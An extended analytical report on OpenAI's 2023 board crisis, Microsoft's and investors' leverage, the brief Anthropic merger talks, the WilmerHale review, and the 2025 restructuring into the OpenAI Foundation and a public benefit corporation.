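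It is much less clear that the employees were entitled to choose the outcome. They could have demanded the evidence, an outside investigation and a guarantee that the share sale would go ahead, with Altman suspended in the meantime. Those demands would have been hard to refuse, and they would have met every complaint except that of people who wanted Altman back whatever he had done. Instead, the employees demanded his reinstatement without having seen any evidence, even though they faulted the directors for showing none when they dismissed him.

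The employees could reply that there was no time for an investigation. It would have taken months, recruiters were already calling, and OpenAI customers were contacting rivals about a backup supplier. That is a fair reason for wanting Altman back at work quickly, but it does not explain why all the directors who had accused him had to leave before anyone had looked into the accusations.

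## Microsoft, the investors and the merger talks with Anthropic

The employees could threaten to leave together because Microsoft had offered to hire them as a group. Neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a vote on OpenAI's board or a contractual right to overrule it. But the directors could only control the staff, computers and money that OpenAI had, and they could not keep any of these by a vote. The staff were free to resign, Microsoft supplied the computers, and future funding depended on investors who had just watched the directors dismiss a popular chief executive without saying why.

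### What Microsoft had bought

Microsoft invested its $13 billion in three rounds. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a court filing by Musk's lawyers that describes the terms. Musk was suing Microsoft, so his lawyers had an interest in making the deals look as commercial as possible, but Quartz (2026) gives the same sums for the three rounds in its report of the trial.

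| Year | Investment | Cap on Microsoft's return | OpenAI technology Microsoft could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | One model |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Any model developed during the agreement, except AGI |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising by 20% a year | Everything developed before or during the agreement, except AGI |

Microsoft could also place up to 20 of its employees at OpenAI. Under the 2023 terms, Microsoft would receive 49 percent of the profits and the nonprofit 2 percent, until outside investors had collected returns that Musk's lawyers put at $261 billion. Aprill and colleagues could not find the nonprofit's exact share. If the lawyers' figure is right, the nonprofit controlled the whole business but would have received almost none of its profits for many years.

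OpenAI had advised investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation", but Microsoft's executives do not seem to have done so. Microsoft's chief financial officer wrote in an internal email that the cap on the first deal was not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", and called the deal a good investment.

OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power as well as cash. Quartz reported that Microsoft sold it computing power at a reduced price early on and expected some promotional benefit in return. When the judge asked Sutskever whether OpenAI could have made its technology powerful without a great deal of capital, he said the money made "the difference between an ant and a cat" and added, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

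OpenAI's deal with Microsoft excluded AGI, and OpenAI had said publicly that the nonprofit's board would decide when the company had built it. On paper, the directors could therefore one day have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's most valuable work. That power gave them no leverage in November 2023, because nobody was claiming that OpenAI had built AGI.

### Nadella's offer to the staff

Nadella testified that he had no warning of the dismissal and was "pretty surprised, to say the least". He thought a director should have called him first, because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner, and he called what he saw "amateur city". He asked the directors for specifics but could not get clear answers, and he wondered whether "jealousies" were behind the decision.

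At first Nadella saw only some people leaving OpenAI. Then they began talking about starting their own company, which he told the court was "very concerning". He said Microsoft "wanted to hang on to the band", and he wanted Altman and Brockman to join it rather than become competitors or go to Google or Musk's xAI.

By Monday morning the offer covered everyone at OpenAI. Murati had asked Nadella overnight whether Microsoft would match the staff's pay, and at 7:10 he confirmed that it would, according to messages in Internal Tech Emails. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that compensating the staff for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's, Heath reported.

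Even the higher figure was about a third of the $86 billion at which investors were about to value OpenAI. Microsoft already had the right to use OpenAI's existing models, so by hiring the staff it would have obtained most of what made the company valuable without paying the nonprofit anything. It would presumably also have owned whatever the team built next, including any AGI. Nadella may have thought of this as a rescue, and it was one for the employees, but its effect on the nonprofit would have been close to that of a takeover.

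None of the accounts describes Nadella threatening to cut off OpenAI's computing or funding. He didn't need to, because offering the employees jobs had already made their threat to resign credible. The directors could hardly accuse him of exceeding his rights, since anyone may offer a job.

Nadella was also taking part in the negotiations. On Sunday morning Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo wanted until the end of the day to get the board to agree on an arrangement. "satya and i said that doesn't work," Altman wrote, adding that they needed to start preparing a "plan b". The claim that Nadella helped reject the directors' timetable rests only on Altman's word. But that evening Murati asked Nadella to join her meeting with the board, and told Altman she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". She described Nadella as diplomatic on the call. The directors were discussing their decision with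 Altman's most powerful supporter, though they had refused to let Altman himself come in.

### "Below them, above them, around them"

As people asked what would happen to Microsoft's customers if OpenAI disappeared, Nadella told Kara Swisher in an interview, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability." He added, "We are below them, above them, around them" (The American Bazaar).

Zilis recalled the remark at the 2026 trial. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that she took it to mean Microsoft had complete control, which she called "terrifying" because she and others had worked hard for something quite different. The events of November 2023 had changed her view of the Microsoft deal. She had sat on OpenAI's board, so she knew how the founders had meant the structure to work, but she was also a witness for Musk in a lawsuit that named Microsoft as a defendant.

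Nadella gave the jury a more technical explanation. "Below" meant the computing power that OpenAI's models ran on, "around" meant the API, through which other programmers use the models, and "above" meant products such as Microsoft's assistant, Copilot (Field and Lopatto). He said he had been trying to reassure customers, and that Microsoft had "agency" and would still have a position in the technology if OpenAI imploded.

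His explanation is more plausible than Zilis's, since a company in complete control of OpenAI would not have learned of the dismissal so late or struggled to get answers about it. But even on his reading, the remark was bad news for the directors. They could hope that Microsoft would accept their decision if it needed OpenAI to survive, but Nadella was telling the world that Microsoft could manage without OpenAI. That was less true in the long run, because Microsoft had rights to the existing models but would still need people to build better ones, which is why Nadella was so keen to hire OpenAI's staff.

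### The venture investors

The venture capital firms had less leverage than Microsoft because they supplied no computing power and held no rights to the technology. Some looked into suing, though they had few legal grounds. They could do more by backing the employees, and Shontell reported that one firm helped draft the petition. The planned share sale also gave them influence over the staff.

Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early investor in OpenAI, attacked the directors in an opinion article for The Information. He argued that their belief in effective altruism, and their misapplication of it, could have delayed enormous benefits to the world. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

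Khosla had money at stake, but his argument was about humanity's interests. A board with a duty to humanity has to consider the harm of delaying AI's benefits, and the directors never publicly explained how they had weighed it.

Khosla's article is much weaker as an explanation of why the directors dismissed Altman. Sutskever and Murati supplied most of the memo, and its complaints were largely about lying and management. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI*, a commentary on Sutskever's deposition, argues that effective altruism was a scapegoat that let people overlook Altman's conduct, and that the dispute was mostly about ordinary business issues. Thezvi sympathises with the people Khosla attacked, but Sutskever's testimony supports him on this point.

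### What the investors could fairly complain about

The investors had agreed in writing that the mission came before their profits. They still had a reasonable complaint, because they had accepted the risk of losing money for the sake of the mission, but not through careless management.

When the directors dismissed Altman, they meant to keep the company and run it better, and did not claim to be sacrificing it for humanity's sake. They put it in danger because they had not planned for what would follow. Other people had also relied on them to be competent, including Microsoft's customers, who used OpenAI's models through Copilot and bore the risk without a share of any profits.

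Investors could also argue that the mission depended on their money. Altman testified that in 2023 it became clear OpenAI would need far more computing power, both for research and for its products (Lopatto and Field 2026). If so, a board that frightened off investors was harming the mission as well as the company. Campbell disagreed, telling the court that more computing power was needed for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" (Piedmont Exedra). Research on the safety of existing models may be possible with less computing power. But the Charter committed OpenAI to being at the cutting edge, and donations could not pay for that.

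Microsoft's complaint that nobody consulted it is less persuasive. It invested $13 billion without obtaining a board seat or, apparently, any right to hear in advance about a change of chief executive. Yet it could negotiate for terms it cared about. According to Musk's lawyers, for example, OpenAI agreed at Microsoft's request to leave the promised 20-fold return out of its public announcement of the first deal.

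The directors also had a good reason not to tell Nadella in advance. He worked closely with Altman, and they feared that Altman would defeat them if he found out. McCauley testified that she had believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". The board would lose much of that protection if it had to clear its choice of chief executive with its largest investor.

Despite this, the directors could have prepared to speak to Nadella within minutes of the dismissal. They could have given him a few examples in confidence and told him who would run the company and how service to customers would continue. He might still have sided with Altman, but Microsoft would have had less reason to think it was dealing with amateurs.

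### The call with Anthropic

While Microsoft was courting OpenAI's staff, the directors were talking to Anthropic, a competitor. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela had left senior jobs at OpenAI in 2020 over disagreements about how to run an AI company, given the speed and possible dangers of the technology (The Information). They founded Anthropic with other former colleagues.

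Parts of Sutskever's deposition appear in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He testified that Toner told the other directors on Saturday 18 November, or possibly the Sunday, about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI "and take over its leadership". He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first contact. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis, who were excited but raised practical obstacles. He said the talks went on "extremely briefly" and did not progress.

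Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea of merging with Anthropic. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and remembered Toner as the most supportive, though he could not say whether anyone had argued for the merger. Asked why he opposed it, he said only, "I just didn't want to." His memo about Altman suggests a possible reason. In it he criticised Altman for not rejecting Dario Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever, then chief scientist, thought those demands unfair and would have had little wish to work under Amodei.

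Toner disputed parts of this as soon as the deposition became public. She wrote on social media that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen", and that she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that the other directors supported a merger (Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*). She did not deny that the call took place, and Sutskever confirmed at trial that there had been merger talks (The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026).

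The Information reported a third version during the 2023 crisis, citing a person with direct knowledge. According to this source, OpenAI's board approached Amodei about replacing Altman, and the proposed merger was part of its effort to persuade him. He quickly declined the job because of his position at Anthropic.

The accounts disagree most about who initiated the talks, and the public evidence does not settle the question. They differ less on how much the directors liked the idea. Toner testified that the directors had discussed both a merger and Amodei as chief executive, and that "it" was an option worth considering, though she may have meant either. Sutskever, who hated the idea, might easily have taken the others' willingness to listen as support. thezvi finds Toner's denial highly credible and calls the episode unrelated to the dismissal. The second judgement is safer, because nothing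 in the evidence suggests that anyone discussed the merger before Altman's dismissal.

The directors seem to have turned to Anthropic because they were running out of options. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a brief summary of a press report, says that the whole executive team was threatening to resign and that Murati, whom the board had expected to steady the company, became unwilling to stay as interim chief executive. Nobody has explained in detail the practical obstacles to a merger. Marketing AI Institute guesses that the investors' agreements were the problem. This is plausible, because Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology and Anthropic had taken money from Microsoft's rivals, Amazon and Google.

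### Whether the Charter called for a merger

OpenAI had promised in its Charter that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The aim was to prevent a race late in AGI development that left no time for safety. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

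Anthropic arguably met the first half of the condition, since its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety and Toner had just praised it for holding back its chatbot. Sceptics could reply that Anthropic was also competing hard with OpenAI for customers and researchers.

It did not meet the other conditions. The directors would have needed to believe that Anthropic was more likely than not to build AGI by November 2025, and before OpenAI did. None of them has claimed this, and OpenAI was generally thought to be ahead. The promised response also does not fit the proposal well, since a company can assist a competitor by sharing computers or researchers without letting the competitor's executives take over.

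But the Charter describes when OpenAI must help a competitor and doesn't forbid it from helping in other cases, so the directors could still have agreed to a merger if they thought it was best for humanity. In 2019 OpenAI had warned investors that they might lose out in a merger meant to avoid a dangerous race. Investors could have objected that the directors were merging because they had mishandled a dismissal, not to avoid such a race, but it would have been harder to claim that they hadn't been told a merger was possible.

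### The objection that Toner had a conflict of interest

OpenAI's lawyer spent part of the deposition tracing connections between Toner and Anthropic. Toner and Karnofsky, the former OpenAI director who is married to Daniela Amodei, had both been associated with Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. Toner had also published a paper praising Anthropic the month before the chief executive's dismissal. Together, these facts suggest that Toner dismissed him and then tried to give his company to her friends.

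The connections are real, but the published excerpts of the lawyer's questioning do not show that Toner worked for Anthropic, owned shares in it or was paid by it. Knowing a company's founders through a charity is a much weaker interest than owning part of the company. The same network also had ties to OpenAI, on whose board Karnofsky had served.

According to Heath, Toner testified that the board had already decided a director could not be closely involved with a company training its own advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. She was explaining why she had resisted an attempt by Altman and Brockman in April 2023 to remove D'Angelo, whose company, Quora, sold access to models made by others, including Anthropic. By that standard, neither D'Angelo nor Toner had a disqualifying conflict. The evidence for the rule comes from Toner herself, but the discussion she described took place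 months before anyone proposed the merger.

However, a rule about who may sit on a board does not settle who should judge a particular deal. Toner had recently compared the two companies in print and judged Anthropic more favourably. If the talks had become serious, she should have told the other directors about her connections to Anthropic and let someone else lead, and the board should have asked an outsider to assess the terms. The talks ended before any of this mattered much. Their failure is the best evidence that she did not force the idea through, although according to Sutskever, Anthropic raised the obstacles, not the board.

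### Two takeovers

That Sunday evening, Murati told Altman that the directors did not want him in control of AGI. Altman, who had just offered not to come back, texted her, "what if msft acquires openai?" and "would that provide the governance the board wants?"

Altman had a point about one of the board's problems. The directors had complained that they could not supervise him, and if he had run a division of Microsoft, Nadella probably could have, with a large staff and the power to check what Altman said. But Nadella would have been supervising him for Microsoft's shareholders, not humanity. Altman testified that he was tempted to go to Microsoft and do pure research, but went back to OpenAI because he "cared about the mission and the people", which suggests he too saw a difference between the two places.

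An acquisition would still have been better for the nonprofit than letting Microsoft hire OpenAI's employees, because Microsoft would have had to pay for the nonprofit's stake.

The merger with Anthropic would have preserved more of OpenAI's purpose, at least on paper. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. That commitment was weaker than the Charter's but stronger than Microsoft's. A merger would also have left one fewer leading developer in the race that OpenAI had worried about in its Charter, but it would have concentrated more power in one company and made its leaders' mistakes harder for anyone else to correct. The public accounts do not say whether OpenAI's nonprofit would have controlled the combined business. Without that control, the directors would have been trusting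 the Amodeis much as they had once trusted Altman.

The Anthropic plan also had a practical weakness. The employees wanted Altman back, and Microsoft was offering them the chance to work for him, while Anthropic would have put a competitor in charge of them. Some might have accepted this, especially those most worried about safety. If most had refused, Anthropic would have acquired OpenAI's models and contracts, but the people who could build the next models would have gone to Microsoft. Staff were already suspicious by that Sunday evening, when Altman asked Murati whether the directors wanted OpenAI's technology to go to Anthropic and told her, "that's what team thinks".

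## Altman's return and the review of his dismissal

The directors did not accept either takeover. On the evening of Sunday 19 November they appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming site Twitch. Two days later they agreed to give the job back to Altman.

### From Shear's appointment to the settlement

Before they turned to Shear, the directors came close to a deal for Altman's return. According to press reports on Saturday 18 November, they had agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but a deadline passed without a final deal. On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating, while Murati, Kwon and Lightcap pressed for a new board.

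The directors had made Murati chief executive in Altman's place, but she was trying to rehire him. Instead of agreeing, they looked for another chief executive. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, reportedly turned them down, as did Amodei.

The directors had the authority to appoint Shear but could not make employees work under him. Dozens of employees announced they were leaving, and within hours hundreds had signed the letter to the board. Shear said he would investigate the dismissal, but his main contribution seems to have been helping to end the dispute. Altman later credited him with a "key and constructive role" in reaching the settlement.

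The two sides reached an agreement on Tuesday 21 November, though some accounts date it to the 22nd. On 29 November OpenAI published messages in which Altman and Taylor told staff the terms. Fortune (2023) reported that day that Altman and Sutskever were still discussing how Sutskever could keep working at the company. The table compares the terms with what Altman's side had wanted, according to the employees' letter and press reports.

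| Question | What Altman's side wanted | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman | Both back | Both back, but without board seats |
| The four directors who dismissed Altman | All to resign | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left; D'Angelo stayed |
| New directors | Two independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor, as chair, and the economist Larry Summers |
| The accusations against Altman | A statement clearing him of wrongdoing | An independent review |
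| Microsoft | A board seat | A nonvoting observer |

The directors who dismissed Altman gave up more than he did, since he returned as CEO and they lost their majority on the board. But Altman also compromised by accepting D'Angelo, who had voted to remove him, as one of the new board's three members. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Altman had repeatedly insisted that every director who supported his removal should resign.

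If the reports from that Saturday are right, the directors had been ready to resign as a group, so they also did better by holding out. Under the final terms, one of them stayed, Altman lost his board seat, and there would be a review of his conduct. The directors risked losing the whole company to get those terms, and it is hard to say the terms were worth that risk. But they were a gain for a board that by then had almost no support inside OpenAI.

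### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the review. They interviewed several law firms and on 8 December hired WilmerHale, a large American firm. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and read more than 30,000 documents. Three months later, on 8 March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of their findings:

- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the dismissal.
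- The board's announcement of 17 November had accurately recounted its decision and its reasons.
- The directors had not acted out of worry about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing AI, the state of its finances, or what it had told customers, investors and partners.
- The directors had expected to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that they would destabilise the company.
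- They had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns.
- They had acted "within its broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The board, now Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his seat. Taylor called the conclusion unanimous, so D'Angelo had apparently gone from signing Altman's dismissal to endorsing his leadership in less than four months. The board also elected Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo as new directors. It tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, opened an anonymous hotline for employees and created a committee on the mission.

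Taylor and Summers had taken no part in the dismissal and so had no reason to defend it, but they had some reason to defend Altman's return, because they had joined the board as part of the same settlement. Before they had hired any lawyers, Taylor told staff that the board was "thrilled" to have Altman back. Altman thanked Taylor and Summers for putting their lives on hold "to support the mission". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* noted that all but one of the original directors had gone. Carlton Fields' *Simon Gaugush Quoted in Bloomberg Law* reports that Gaugush, a lawyer, told Bloomberg Law the investigation felt "more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees.

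The result was not entirely in Altman's favor. The committee published a finding that the old board had described its reasons accurately, which it would probably not have done if it had wanted only to clear him. Taylor went further, telling reporters that the lawyers had concluded the old board "acted in good faith", according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

Supporters of both sides have read more into the summary than it contains. The finding about the announcement means that the directors really had lost confidence in Altman for the reason they gave, but it does not establish that he had misled them. The phrase "did not mandate removal" means only that his conduct did not oblige the board to dismiss him, and few dismissals of chief executives are obligatory. The lawyers concluded that the directors were free to dismiss Altman or keep him, which leaves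 open whether dismissing him was wise.

In her deposition, Toner said that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. According to Local News Matters (2026), she also testified that OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and that Altman had told the board it did not need one. Her charge is more serious than Murati's because it concerns a statement to the directors. It also conflicts with Murati's evidence that the model did get a safety review, if both women meant the same model. Toner's account is still compatible with the lawyers' finding about safety, because their list of things the dismissal was not about does not include what Altman told the directors.

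### What the public was not told

OpenAI's summary included no example of anything Altman had said or hidden. In November, employees had complained that the old board would not give its evidence. The new board had far more evidence and also published hardly any of it. It had some good reasons, since many witnesses still worked for Altman, but like the old board, it could have given an example or two without exposing anyone.

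It is unclear whether a full report exists. OODAloop wrote in March 2024 that the lawyers had submitted their report and that OpenAI had published only a summary. OpenAI's own statement mentions no such document and says only that the lawyers had briefed the committee several times. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that the investigation had produced no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this.

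Lawyers sometimes report orally so that there is no document for an opponent in a lawsuit to demand. This is a sensible precaution for an ordinary company, but a charity's directors have to answer to the public, and without a written report no attorney general, later director or historian can check the summary against the findings. If The New Yorker is right, the few paragraphs that OpenAI published are the fullest written account of what the lawyers learned.

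Zilis made a similar criticism at the 2026 trial. Robertson and colleagues reported that she said she was concerned about the directors being "expelled", but was most worried that the firm had not told the public what really happened. She had left the board before the dismissal, and during the crisis she texted Altman that she had "no idea what's going on", so she is a poor witness to what the lawyers found. But she didn't need inside knowledge to see that the public had been told very little, which anyone can confirm by reading the summary.

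In 2024, after Toner had given her account on a podcast, Taylor and Summers publicly called Altman "highly forthcoming". A commenter in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a LessWrong forum discussion, replied that he would of course seem forthcoming to new directors at first, and that the question was whether he had hidden things from the old ones. Murati's testimony gives the commenter some support. She said that the problems with Altman continued after his return and that he still told people what they wanted to hear. She saw him at work every day, while Taylor and Summers dealt with him as directors who could dismiss him.

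Outsiders also know little about some of the board's remedies. In a May 2026 letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026), part of the US Congress, wrote that it understood the new board had set up an audit committee to review potential conflicts of interest, including Altman's. According to the letter, OpenAI had not disclosed any details, so the public cannot tell whether the audit committee is working well.

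### A lawful dismissal that did not last

No court or regulator ever ruled that the directors lacked the power to dismiss Altman, and the lawyers their successors hired confirmed that they had it. Only the directors could elect new directors, so under the rules Altman could return only because the people who had dismissed him agreed to it.

The directors could decide only who held the post of chief executive, and to make the dismissal last they needed someone the staff would work for. Shear's two days in charge showed how little power the title carried without the staff's support. When an ordinary company's board removes a popular chief executive, it can sometimes rely on large shareholders to support it in public and keep funding the company. OpenAI's directors acted on behalf of humanity, which could not give them public support or money.

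The new directors had the same legal power to dismiss Altman, but they would find it harder to use. In October 2023 a threat to dismiss him was plausible, if only because nobody had tried it. By December he had been dismissed and reinstated, so he, his employees and his investors had good reason to think he could survive another attempt.

### A defeat for the mission

People have interpreted the reversal in at least three ways. One is Zilis's view that the mission had lost. She told the court that everything she and others had put together to keep AI "good for humanity" seemed to have been "ripped out or lost its teeth" (Gold, 2026, *How a mother of Elon Musk’s children became a key witness*). The directors had used the nonprofit's most important power over the company, and people with shares and contracts had made them reverse their decision.

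The two directors who left the board with Sutskever had been among the most concerned about safety, and Campbell told the court she worried that their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience" (The Mendocino Voice). Toner was still concerned about the "fragility" of the Deployment Safety Board when she gave her deposition.

However, this reading equates the directors with the mission. If dismissing Altman was a mistake, reversing it did not harm the mission, even if the pressure to do so was improper. The nonprofit also still controlled the company. Some of the damage Zilis described began before the dismissal, with Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which she had voted for. That deal gave Microsoft much of the position that later made Nadella's offer to the staff so powerful.

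### A failure of execution

On the second reading, the directors had a reasonable case and lost because they handled it badly. WilmerHale's findings that the board rushed, held no inquiry and gave no warning fit this view, as does Murati's behaviour. She had supplied most of the written evidence against Altman, yet the directors could not keep her on their side, which suggests they had prepared badly. Appointing Shear was probably their worst mistake after the dismissal itself. It replaced Murati, whom the staff knew, with a stranger on an evening when many of them were already discussing whether to leave.

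Better execution would have helped, but it probably would not have been enough. Employees would still have had shares to sell, and Microsoft would still have had jobs to offer. Some of the preparations would also have made Altman more likely to find out in time to fight back. Even a well-prepared board would have had a much better chance of suspending him for three months than of keeping him out for good.

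This explanation is compatible with either of the others. It accounts for why the directors lost but leaves open whether humanity was better or worse off as a result.

### A rescue that served the mission

The winning side presented the outcome as good for OpenAI's mission. Altman told staff that Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had worked with him towards the solution "that best serves the mission", and Taylor thanked employees for enabling OpenAI to continue serving it. Sutskever, who had more reason to be bitter than either of them, told the jury in 2026, "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure" (ABC7 News).

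The argument is good if the only alternative was a collapse. Altman wrote that Microsoft had been ready to welcome the whole team "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal", and that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer. Under the settlement, the same people kept building the same systems, but a charity's board oversaw them, as it would not have done at Microsoft. For anyone who doubted that the staff would scatter, this was the better outcome for humanity, even with a weaker board.

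The settlement was better than a collapse, but it looks less impressive compared with what the directors had hoped for, an OpenAI with its staff intact and a chief executive they could believe. By the Tuesday, they had no way to achieve that. Nearly everyone who defended the settlement also gained from it, in money or by keeping a job.

If the mission is larger than OpenAI's structure, as Sutskever remarked, it is presumably larger than the company too. He may not have intended that conclusion, but it is close to what Toner had said. Taylor showed a different priority in his message to staff, promising to improve OpenAI's governance so that "users, customers, employees, partners, and community members" could trust that it would "continue to thrive". He also wrote of serving the mission, and the two aims may well coincide for years. But directors who have promised that OpenAI will thrive would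 find it very difficult to tell its executives, as Toner did, that the mission might not require the company.

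## The 2025 restructuring and the 2026 trial

Less than a year after Altman's return, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained conditions before allowing a revised plan to go ahead. Musk also sued over OpenAI's commercial structure, but lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue.

### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

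Under its existing structure, OpenAI had once advised investors to think of their money as a donation. In 2024, however, it raised money on terms that, according to press reports, would turn the investment into debt if the company did not convert to a more conventional for-profit structure. The nonprofit's directors could still have refused to convert, but the company would then have owed its newest investors their money back.

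OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In the open letter *Not For Private Gain*, former OpenAI employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop the plan. A separate group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025. OpenAI replied that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

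In 2025 OpenAI gave up the first plan and agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her review in October 2024, and her office attributes the decision to "engagement and prompting" by her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Her office may be overstating their role, but OpenAI did need them not to object.

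### What the OpenAI Foundation owns and controls

OpenAI announced on 28 October 2025 that it had completed its restructuring. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, as San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reported. Microsoft received 27 percent, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025), and employees and other investors hold the rest.

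The Foundation controls the company through special Class N shares, not through its 26 percent stake. These shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, as well as the power to remove them. OpenAI set out these terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The word "sole" applies only to appointments, so other shareholders may also be able to remove directors. The Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares, but it must give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

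| Decision | Who makes it | What they must consider |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | The Foundation's board | The mission |
| Halting the release of a model | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Only the mission |
| Other safety and security matters at the company | The company's board, subject to the committee's approval | Only the mission |
| Selling the company or changing its mission | The company's board, with the Foundation's written consent | For the Foundation, the mission |
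| Ordinary business | The company's board and managers | The mission alongside shareholders' interests |

The strictest rule covers safety and security, where the company's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any ...". The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it is more than a promise to an official. The Safety and Security Committee can stop a release that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, the computer science professor Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend all the company's board meetings.

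In its account of the settlement, the Delaware Department of Justice identifies the nonprofit's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" and the attorney general as their representative. In Delaware's view, then, the attorney general represented the people to whom the 2023 directors said they owed a duty.

The weakest part of the arrangement is that nearly the same people sit on both boards, so if the Foundation's directors wanted to overrule the company's board, most of them would be overruling a board they sit on. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. That goes too far, since the nonprofit dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023, but the dismissal lasted only five days, which partly supports his point.

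OpenAI agreed to reduce the overlap by having at least one director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. By September it had not named one, but it had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Vélez and Vince run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an audit by the campaigners behind the open letter.

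In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the campaigners called the settlement "inherently contrary to OpenAI’s charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. That seems about right, since the nonprofit lost its claim to all the profits above a cap but kept a veto over the decisions that most affect public safety.

Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods now last until someone verifies that AGI exists or until 2030, whichever comes first. OpenAI is therefore freer to find other suppliers than it was in November 2023, when Microsoft offered to hire its staff, but it is still a very large Microsoft customer.

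### The missing word "safely"

OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from the description of its mission in its tax filing for 2024. It had previously told the tax authorities that it aimed to build AI that safely benefits humanity.

The legal effect is probably small, because OpenAI promised California that it would not change the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI had also long used the shorter version in public, so the change may only have made the tax filing match that version.

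But the word does affect what counts as success. Suppose a developer takes a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, gets lucky and cures several diseases. It has benefited humanity, but not safely, so it has failed at its mission if the mission includes the word, and can claim success if it doesn't.

Since the restructuring, the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions. If the mission is simply to benefit humanity, a director could argue for a risky release because she expects the benefits to outweigh the danger. She would be following the rule, since she would not be considering shareholders' interests. The rule helps stop directors from putting profit ahead of safety, but it does little to stop them from underestimating the danger out of overconfidence.

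### If a director repeated the 2023 remark

If a director said today, as Toner did, that the end of the company would be consistent with the mission, how well she could defend that claim would depend on which board she was speaking for. Most directors serve on both boards.

A director on the Foundation's board would have a stronger legal answer than Toner had. OpenAI has agreed in writing that the Foundation's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, the mission and the public, and must act to further the mission. None of the terms requires the company to survive. A lawyer who told a director that the company's collapse would automatically breach her duties would be wrong, as OpenAI's lawyer probably was in 2023.

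She would also be putting more of the charity's money at risk. In 2023 the nonprofit was entitled to very little of the company's profits for years to come. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain. A collapse could wipe out most of that, so she would need a much stronger reason than Toner gave. The Foundation could keep making grants without the company only if it had already sold shares.

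On the company's board, her duty would also depend on the subject. If she were discussing whether to release a dangerous model, she could not legally consider shareholders' losses, and her remark would be close to a statement of the rule. If she were discussing an ordinary business matter, she would have to weigh shareholders' interests too, and "consistent with the mission" would not be enough.

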